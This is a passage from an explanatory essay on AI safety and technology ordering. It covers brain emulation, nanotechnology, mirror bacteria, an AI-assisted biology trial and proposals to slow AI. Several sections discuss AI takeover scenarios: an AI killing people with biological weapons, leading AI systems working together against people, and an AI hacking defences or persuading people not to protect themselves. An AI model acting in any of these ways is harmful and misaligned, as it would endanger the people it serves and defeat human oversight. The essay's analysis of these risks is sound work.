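Scanning destroys the brain, which is cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron-microscope images of a whole human brain would fill more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Software traces the neurons and finds the synapses, where neurons connect, but people have to correct its mistakes. The images show shapes but little chemistry, so they don't show how strongly one neuron affects another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue swell so that synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes, and it can also label particular proteins.

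To interpret the scan and check the model, researchers also need recordings of how neurons behave in living brains. The finished model has to calculate the state of every neuron thousands of times a second. For a human brain, this would take roughly 10 billion billion operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a website by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. Memory and the speed of data transfer between chips are now bigger obstacles than calculation.

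The order in which the three technologies mature affects how much warning people would get. If computing power came last, the first emulations would run slowly on enormous machines, and everyone would see faster ones coming. If computers were already powerful and one discovery about neurons completed the model, fast emulations might appear almost at once.

A program can behave like a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the brain processes that cause the person's behaviour.

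### From worms to people

By 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fruit fly, but only for tiny pieces of a mouse or human brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | Worm moves in a simulated environment |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Some circuits, such as those that control the eyes |
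| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole-brain models predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 cells | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The human sample is about a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its cells. The networks the size of a human brain are tests of computers and don't copy any person's brain. The largest, from 2024, had 86 billion simplified neurons and took about two minutes to simulate one second of activity.

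Zanichelli and colleagues found that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain and another $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting the map by hand. AI has since made the corrections much cheaper.

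A map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to emulate it. Biologists have known the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. One reason is that they still can't record a whole brain's activity. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Recording every neuron in a mammal may remain impossible, so researchers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

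Learning is even harder to model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, points out that most emulation work leaves out the changes in synapses that let a brain learn. The best worm model can't learn either. To find the rules that govern these changes, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days, but their sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue. Small chemical changes can matter a great deal, as drunkenness and severe lack of sleep show. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might begin as a recognisable person and gradually become someone else.

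Experts also disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. The physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to model individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, would provide enough detail. Eth doubts this, because much of the brain's work happens inside cells, and because tissue may behave differently in a dish. He thinks emulation will need tiny probes, which nobody has built yet, to measure many neurons and chemicals inside a living brain.

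Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth compares three kinds of human-level AI: AI that programmers design from scratch, neuromorphic AI, and emulation. Using arguments rather than measurements, he plots how safe each is likely to be against how closely it resembles a human brain. The curve is J-shaped, with moderate safety for AI designed from scratch, less for neuromorphic AI, and the most for emulation. It dips because more brain-like systems are messier, which makes it harder to give them chosen values, and then rises because a very close copy of a human brain brings human values with it.

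Eth ranks emulation highest for several reasons. Programmers would not have to define fairness or happiness, because a copied person already has some idea of both. Brains tolerate small faults, so a minor copying mistake might do little damage. Psychologists and psychiatrists know how to screen people for antisocial tendencies and could screen emulations in much the same way. People could also choose whom to copy. Eth expects most would prefer someone more ethical than themselves, though he accepts that a rich, malicious person might pay for his own upload.

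Eth also expects a slow takeoff. The world already has billions of human-level minds, and none has taken it over. The brain's tangled structure would make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have time to stop a dangerous one.

Computing requirements support him, at least for the first emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, and that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run 50 emulations. The estimate is rough, and the author wrote the memo with help from an AI model. The memo estimates that an emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, but 20,000 H100s hold only 1.6 petabytes, so each emulation might need two or three times as many chips.

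Later emulations could spread much faster. Once computers were cheap, a company could run a million copies of one person, and they might cooperate better than a million strangers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also suggests that emulation could arrive abruptly, because researchers would be copying a working mind rather than designing one. Bostrom adds that a slow takeoff has a drawback too, because it makes competition among several powers more likely.

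### Stopping halfway

Bostrom's main worry is that research on emulation may first lead to neuromorphic AI, which may be less safe than either full emulation or AI that isn't modelled on the brain.

Eth would speed up emulation only if doing so didn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He proposes developing the tiny probes early, because he thinks emulation needs them and neuromorphic AI probably doesn't. The probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI designed from scratch. Eth thinks they would still reduce the danger overall, because emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, so a small boost is more likely to change which of those two comes first than to put neuromorphic AI ahead of AI designed from scratch.

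So far, brain research seems to have had little effect on when powerful AI will arrive. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. But a programme big enough to produce an emulation before ordinary AI would cost far more and teach people far more about the brain.

Inaccurate emulation is another way to end up in the dip. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of the study guide to Bostrom's book, notes that an emulation might need to be more accurate to keep a person's values than to do a person's job. If a company stopped improving its emulations once they could write software or run a factory, they might lack the compassion of the people they were copied from. Psychiatrists might miss the fault, because a damaged copy could have disorders that no living person has ever had.

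### Are human values good enough?

Even a perfect copy of a human brain would have human faults. Bostrom points out that people are often not very nice, and that nobody knows how an emulation would behave after someone modified it to be cleverer. One participant in the study group proposed copying elephants, which don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

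A trustworthy person might also change after becoming an emulation. She could live for centuries, meet thousands of copies of herself, and hold more power than any politician. Psychologists have no experience with people in that position, so her good behavior before the scan may not predict much about her behavior afterward.

Eth's comparison has also become less favourable to emulation since he made it in 2017. He assumed that programmers would have to build values into AI almost from nothing, but today's AI systems learn from human writing and already have a detailed picture of what people value. The 2026 memo adds that researchers can see more of what goes on inside these systems than inside a brain. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An accurate copy of a decent person would be more likely to care.

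### Would kindness survive competition?

Eth tests his argument against the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world of emulated workers, or ems. In Hanson's scenario, once renting an em costs less than hiring a human, employers make millions of copies, and ems soon do almost all the work. Employers choose whom to copy, how to train the ems and what small changes to make to their minds based on what earns the most money.

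Eth hoped that people would be chosen through public debate, which might select the kindest candidates, but a labour market selects the most profitable ones. Suppose 99 per cent of ems are kind and 1 per cent are ruthless, and that the number of ruthless ems grows 5 per cent faster each month because they earn slightly more. The ruthless ems would outnumber the kind ones in less than eight years. If the kind ems earned slightly more instead, they would keep their majority.

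Hanson's forecast is fairly hopeful. He expects most ems to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. He also finds weaker evidence that they would be more trustworthy, more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. Such workers might be good at making advanced AI safe. But employers want workers who are trustworthy towards them, not necessarily kind to everyone else, and an em that never disobeyed could reliably help a dictator. Eth also accepts that firms in such a competitive economy might neglect safety to be the first to build advanced AI.

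Governments could limit this selection by licensing each copy or banning changes to an em's character. They would have to act together, because a country that allowed ruthless ems could gain an economic advantage over the rest.

Hanson's economy could not begin until emulations were much cheaper. The 2026 memo puts the cost of running one at about $40,000 an hour. Since an emulation might think at one to five times human speed, work that takes a human an hour would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, against about $200 for a senior human expert. If the cost halved every two years, emulations would take 11 to 15 years to become as cheap as that expert. Ordinary AI would probably have taken over much of the work by then.

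### The second transition

Bostrom argues that AI that doesn't have to imitate a brain will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so a world that built emulations first would later go through a second dangerous transition, to AI. If AI came first and went well, the later arrival of emulations would not pose a comparable danger.

Eth replies that emulations would make the second transition safer, because a team of brilliant, careful emulations, thinking faster than any human, would have a better chance of aligning AI than we have. They could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks emulations would narrow the gap between the new AI and the minds trying to control it, and that whoever led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. He still finds the overall effect on risk unclear.

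The help might be smaller than Eth expects. He cites Hanson's estimate that ems might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as people, but the 2026 memo puts the limit for early ems at about five times human speed. Only a few could run at once. The high costs that would stop early emulations from taking over the world would also limit how much safety research they could do.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. It uses five probabilities:

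- *a* is the chance of existential catastrophe if ordinary AI comes first.
- *n* is the chance that a programme to develop emulation produces neuromorphic AI first.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if that happens.
- *w* is the chance of catastrophe during a transition to emulations.
- *b* is the chance of catastrophe during the later transition to AI, if the world has got through the first one.

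Emulation first is safer if

*n·c* + (1 − *n*)·[*w* + (1 − *w*)·*b*] < *a*

The first term covers the case in which neuromorphic AI arrives instead. The bracketed part covers both transitions, because a catastrophe can happen in the first or, if the world survives that, in the second.

Suppose ordinary AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, the transition to emulations carries a 5 per cent risk, and emulations cut the later AI risk to 20 per cent. If there is no chance of neuromorphic AI, the total risk of pursuing emulation first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24 per cent, which is safer than developing ordinary AI first. But if pursuing emulation has a 30 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total becomes 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.24, or about 32 per cent, slightly more than the 30 per cent risk from ordinary AI.

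These figures are only illustrative. With the other figures fixed, emulation first loses its advantage once the chance of neuromorphic AI, *n*, exceeds about 23 per cent. If *n* is 30 per cent, emulations would have to reduce the later AI risk from 30 per cent to about 17 per cent for the plan to break even. So someone could agree with Eth about everything else but reject his conclusion because they chose a modestly higher *n*.

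Waiting for emulation also adds state risk. If emulation took 30 years longer than ordinary AI, and other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk in the favourable case would rise from 24 to about 26 per cent. The highest tolerable chance of neuromorphic AI would fall from 23 to about 15 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the world can choose what to build first. If ordinary AI had a 90 per cent chance of arriving before emulation whatever the programme did, the favourable case would lower the total risk only from 30 per cent to 29.4. The 2026 memo predicts that ordinary AI will arrive first, and that even with its help a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. The emulation would therefore arrive in time only if governments stopped AI at roughly the human level and the ban held. A ban with a one-in-twelve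 chance of collapsing each month would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a year. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would bring it forward by about nine days, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

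## Nanotechnology, engineered biology and the case for building defences first

People who want enhancement or emulation to come before superintelligent AI are trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) turned this idea into a general policy called differential technological development. The policy is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The paper's main examples were molecular nanotechnology and engineered pathogens.

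### Why order may matter more than speed

Bostrom thinks that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach could be fatal if the product copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders have more influence over how quickly each technology develops, and sometimes over which comes first, than over whether it is developed at all.

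Suppose a new weapon is 20 years away and a defence against it is 25 years away, so the world will be exposed for five years. If extra funding brings both forward by five years, the exposure starts sooner and lasts just as long. If it brings only the defence forward, the exposure disappears.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population might do nothing to another that is already immune. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against no matter what people build first. The only protection against those would be never to develop the technology.

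Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a version of the policy that also considers who controls the defences. He first set it out in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc* (2025) he defines defensive acceleration as building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and more secure software.

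Buterin defends each part of the policy by describing what could go wrong without it. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, they risk either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. If they favour defence but centralise it, the central authority may become the danger. If they try to stop progress, those who cheat will get ahead.

Bostrom is more willing than Buterin to rely on central power. He counts surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, and argues that in an extreme case other countries could be justified in attacking a state that refused to regulate nanotechnology. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep", by spreading defences widely, than hunt down every attacker. Widely held defences work well against threats that do limited damage when a few people are unprotected, as with most diseases, but much less well against a weapon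 that could destroy the whole biosphere from one unprotected spot.

### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed an assembler, a programmable machine smaller than a cell that would hold reactive molecules in place and bond them to an object a few atoms at a time. Given a design, raw materials and energy, it could build a wide range of things with every atom where the designer wanted it. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins.

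A single assembler would be almost useless. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. To finish in an hour would take about 14 million billion assemblers, so Drexler suggested that they build one another. If each made a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, the number after *t* seconds would be

*N* = 2^(*t*/1,000)

There would be about 69 billion assemblers after ten hours and enough for the kilogram of diamond after 15. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if they had not run out of raw materials long before.

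Production on this scale could make most goods nearly as cheap as the materials and energy used to make them. Drexler also expected computers smaller than a cell and medical machines that would repair damaged tissue from inside.

The same abilities would make devastating weapons. Bostrom imagines somebody releasing bacterium-sized machines that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. They could destroy the biosphere by consuming it, poisoning it or blocking out the sunlight. He thinks such machines would be easier to design than a defence against them. He also thinks they would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because they would need no rare isotopes or large factories. He reports an argument that rival states with nanotechnology would have strong reasons to build up their arsenals quickly and to strike first.

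People often call runaway replicators "grey goo". Bostrom worries less about an accident than about an attack, because engineers could make the replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, or design them to stop working after any mutation. Drexler and Chris Phoenix went further in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that nanotechnology doesn't need free-roaming replicators at all, since a desktop factory that is fixed in place and dependent on its supplies could make the parts for another. Somebody would have to build a runaway replicator on purpose, and they considered other misuse, such as new weapons, a more pressing danger.

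Nielsen takes grey goo more seriously. He says something similar has already happened twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. Both are good examples of replicators transforming a planet, but they took many millions of years.

### Could anyone build one?

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler's arms would be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough arms to control every atom in a reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atoms being moved would bond to the arms and could not be released.

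Drexler and Smalley debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed a finger for every atom. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. He cited enzymes and ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can control reactions. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that his designs resembled factories more than enzymes and did not need water.

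Both were partly right. Cells show that programmable molecular machines are possible, but not that such machines could build diamond in a vacuum. Drexler had answered the objection about fingers but had not shown that his alternative would work.

*A Matter of Size*, the US National Research Council's 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme, concluded that scientists could in theory calculate the performance of the systems Drexler proposed, but couldn't reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, how fast they would run or how often they would make mistakes. It didn't rule the proposals out, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Even a low error rate would matter, because if copying an assembler took a billion steps and one step in a million failed, every copy would contain about 1,000 faults.

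Progress since then has been impressive but narrow. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described in *Nature* an 11-qubit processor it had built by using a scanning tunnelling microscope to position phosphorus atoms in silicon. Biochemists can now design proteins that don't exist in nature and fold DNA into small moving devices. None of these methods can build whatever an engineer specifies or copy its own machinery, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a general assembler.

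### Mirror bacteria

Biology can produce self-copying things without an assembler. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

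The immune systems of people, animals and plants partly rely on recognising the shapes of natural molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it either. The scientists feared that it could cause deadly infections in many species and spread through the environment. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

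Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells but gave up the idea. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should lie. This is hard to settle. Mirror-image molecules are harmless in themselves and might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but better methods for making large ones also bring a complete mirror cell closer.

### How much does AI help a novice?

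Dangerous biology also requires laboratory skill, and many people worry that AI will supply it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced only a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

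Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

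So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks, so a real attempt would have been harder. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, and it didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists.

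### Defences against disease

Buterin's most detailed defence is against airborne disease. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of four, rapid testing by a factor of three, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

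Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that number down to one or less, so outbreaks would tend to die out. But if only half of transmission happened where the air was cleaner, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and the three measures together would cut it by a factor of about seven. That would be enough to stop the spread of a disease that each patient normally passes to six others, but not measles.

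Buterin accepts that a full biological attack by an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. His estimates don't cover mirror bacteria, which he mentions as a separate threat.

### The argument for AI before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He thought the world would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If that went well, the superintelligence could help design defences against replicators, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and a reliable defence. It could also reduce the state risk from pathogens. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make AI safer.

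Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in his chapter on AI and global risk. He added that nanotechnology would supply enormously powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build without making it easier to align. *Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's later reasons for thinking faster hardware is probably bad. Developers could rely more on brute force and would need to understand less about what they were building. An AI might improve faster once it arrived, leaving people less time to react. Small projects, which may care less about safety, would also have a better chance of building AI.

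Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the nanotechnology risk to 1 per cent. The total risk in each order is then

nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28 per cent

AI first: 1 − 0.80 × 0.99 = about 21 per cent

If the better computers raised the AI risk to 25 per cent, the total for nanotechnology first would be 32.5 per cent.

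This argument doesn't show that AI should come soon. In the example, developing AI first loses its advantage if rushing raises the AI risk from 20 per cent to more than about 27 per cent. People could also get AI before nanotechnology by delaying nanotechnology, which would require little sacrifice while nobody is close to building an assembler. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable, but by 2014 he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk of AI.

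*Superintelligence 27* includes Kenzi Amodei's suggestion that Bostrom underrates the state risks. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations that have spread through space, so something may usually prevent this. Hostile AI probably isn't the obstacle, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be just as visible. Other dangers may therefore be worse than they look, which would favour reaching a safe superintelligence sooner. But the obstacle may be a step we have already passed, such as the origin of life, and an AI might also destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

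Bostrom's one exception was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human brains, because it would make brains far easier to scan. The argument for developing AI first also applies less well to biotechnology than to nanotechnology, because biotechnology already exists. People can only build defences while both AI and biotechnology improve.

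### Joy and giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or machine might keep copying itself. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should not build the most dangerous technologies and should limit the search for some kinds of knowledge.

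He cited the precedent of the United States, which gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries. An international treaty followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

Yudkowsky's chapter explains why relinquishment is demanding. One well-funded group can speed up a good technology, and a majority can often slow a dangerous one, but giving one up requires everyone to take part. If 50 laboratories could do the same research and each had a 98 per cent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them obeyed would be only about 36 per cent.

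The response to mirror bacteria suggests that Joy's case for relinquishment was not simply naive. Scientists in the field warned of the danger themselves, years before anybody could make the organism, and few people stood to lose money by stopping. AI differs in almost every respect, and nanotechnology would too if it began to look profitable. Relinquishment is most likely to work early, for a narrow technology that few people want.

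### Telling defence from offence

Differential development requires knowing which technologies are protective. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs".

Bostrom gives the example of a pest-control project that nobody would have listed as weapons research. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones.

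Some technologies can help either attackers or defenders. Buterin expects that a powerful AI for finding software bugs would help attackers at first if only they had it, but would favour defence once developers could use it to check their code before release. To encourage defence, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their systems in advance.

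Hospital ventilation, masks and stocks of protective equipment are hard to turn into weapons. Research into how pathogens evade vaccines is much harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same result could be used to improve a vaccine or defeat one. A policy of building defences first is therefore more dependable when it pays for finished protection than when it tries to pick safe research.

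### If AI delivers everything at once

A fast transition might not let anyone choose the order in which these technologies arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence going from designing proteins to working nanotechnology in about a week. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, and thinks even an obedient system would be dangerous in the wrong hands. On this view, someone who builds AI to protect against nanotechnology may get nanotechnology before the protection is ready.

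Bostrom would reply that AI speeds up the defences too. But defences often have to be built and installed as well as designed. Suppose it takes five years to design a weapon, eight years to design a defence, and another five to install the defence everywhere. If work on both designs starts at the same time, the world is exposed for eight years. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the weapon takes six months and the defence takes 5.8 years, including installation. The exposure falls only to 5.3 years. AI would also have to speed up factories and building work to shorten it much further.

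Buterin thinks defences would help even against a very powerful AI. He objects to scenarios in which one AI gains enormous powers of attack while everyone else's defences stay as they are. If the strongest AI could cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could put filters and sensors in our buildings. But his argument fails if the attacker controls local security, hacks every defence at once, or persuades people not to protect themselves. It also requires that someone else have an AI that is nearly as good and willing to help. If all the best systems were working together against people, they could fail to produce the defence that mattered.

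He therefore wants AI abilities spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. This would protect people against a single ruler or rogue machine, but it would also give more people access to Nielsen's recipes. Whether it would make the world safer depends on how many attackers the available defences could withstand.

Buterin says the most compelling objection he received is that there may be too little time. If liability laws proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. For instance, industrial AI chips might stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. This would rely on central control after all, but he would require the bodies to approve all of the chips or none, so they could not favour one user over another.

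## The case for slowing the transition down

Buterin would keep a worldwide cut in computing power in reserve for an emergency. Other writers want governments to slow AI down before anything goes badly wrong. They argue that elections, court cases, experiments and moral debates take about as long as they ever did. If technology speeds up and these don't, people will face more big decisions with less time for each.

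### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, their 2025 paper for Forethought. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

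People can't speed up along with everything else, so a fast transition would do more than make the same events happen sooner. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect something like this because AI research effort is growing far faster than human effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so companies can run roughly 25 times as many models each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI did as much research as people, the total would grow at nearly the AI rate.

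MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. In their cautious scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They think slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in that scenario.

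A large advantage in thinking doesn't remove the physical delays that Amodei lists. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still be very fast if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced much faster than other fields. This supports their forecast better than it supports slowing down, because a century of progress in mathematics would put little strain on a parliament. The strain would come from new weapons and industries, which need physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace, only that it would bring problems that people should prepare for now.

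### What people can't leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these problems "grand challenges". These challenges include AI takeover and new weapons, such as insect-sized drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth. The list also includes lasting concentrations of power, mass manipulation, the rights of digital minds, and a scramble for resources in space.

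Some problems can't wait for superintelligence to solve them. For others, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the sceptical argument that only alignment matters, because the problems won't arise if superintelligence turns out badly, and it can solve them if it turns out well. They think nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's desires will probably come late, so most people would gain little by preparing for them now.

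| Problem | Why people can't leave it to later AI |
|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | It could happen before superintelligence exists, and the group would then control whatever AI came next |
| Mass manipulation | AI may become very persuasive before it can help anyone manage the consequences |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and space | Countries are setting precedents now, and the last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged |
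| Choosing and training leaders | Terms of office last for years, and people need time to learn |
| Sharing power between countries | Countries have most reason to agree while nobody knows who will win |

The last row depends on how much countries value extra power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources available after superintelligence to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, because a fifth would already be enormous. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

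Moral questions are especially hard to settle quickly. Nobody knows which machines, if any, could be conscious, and rules written for humans may not suit digital minds. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, for example, whoever made the most copies would win elections. Societies usually work through such questions by arguing for a long time and correcting their mistakes. In a fast transition, the first answer might become permanent, since a government could use AI to enforce its values indefinitely. AI advisers could help people think faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, but people would still have to learn which advisers to trust.

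### What the slowers propose

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most demanding proposal, a treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that the treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually.

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a similar agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and would track AI chips to check that developers complied. People could keep using current AI systems. MIRI says the halt must last until development could proceed safely, which might take decades.

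The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says scientists, faith leaders and politicians of different parties signed the institute's statement. The statement doesn't explain how to enforce the prohibition.

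The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes a temporary delay. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors call it Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Proposal | When it would start | How long it would last | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
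| Yudkowsky and Soares | As soon as governments agree | No end date | Global ban on advanced AI, its infrastructure and research into algorithms |
| MIRI's draft agreement | As soon as governments agree | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | Limits on training and tracking of chips |
| Future of Life Institute | As soon as governments agree | Until AI is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
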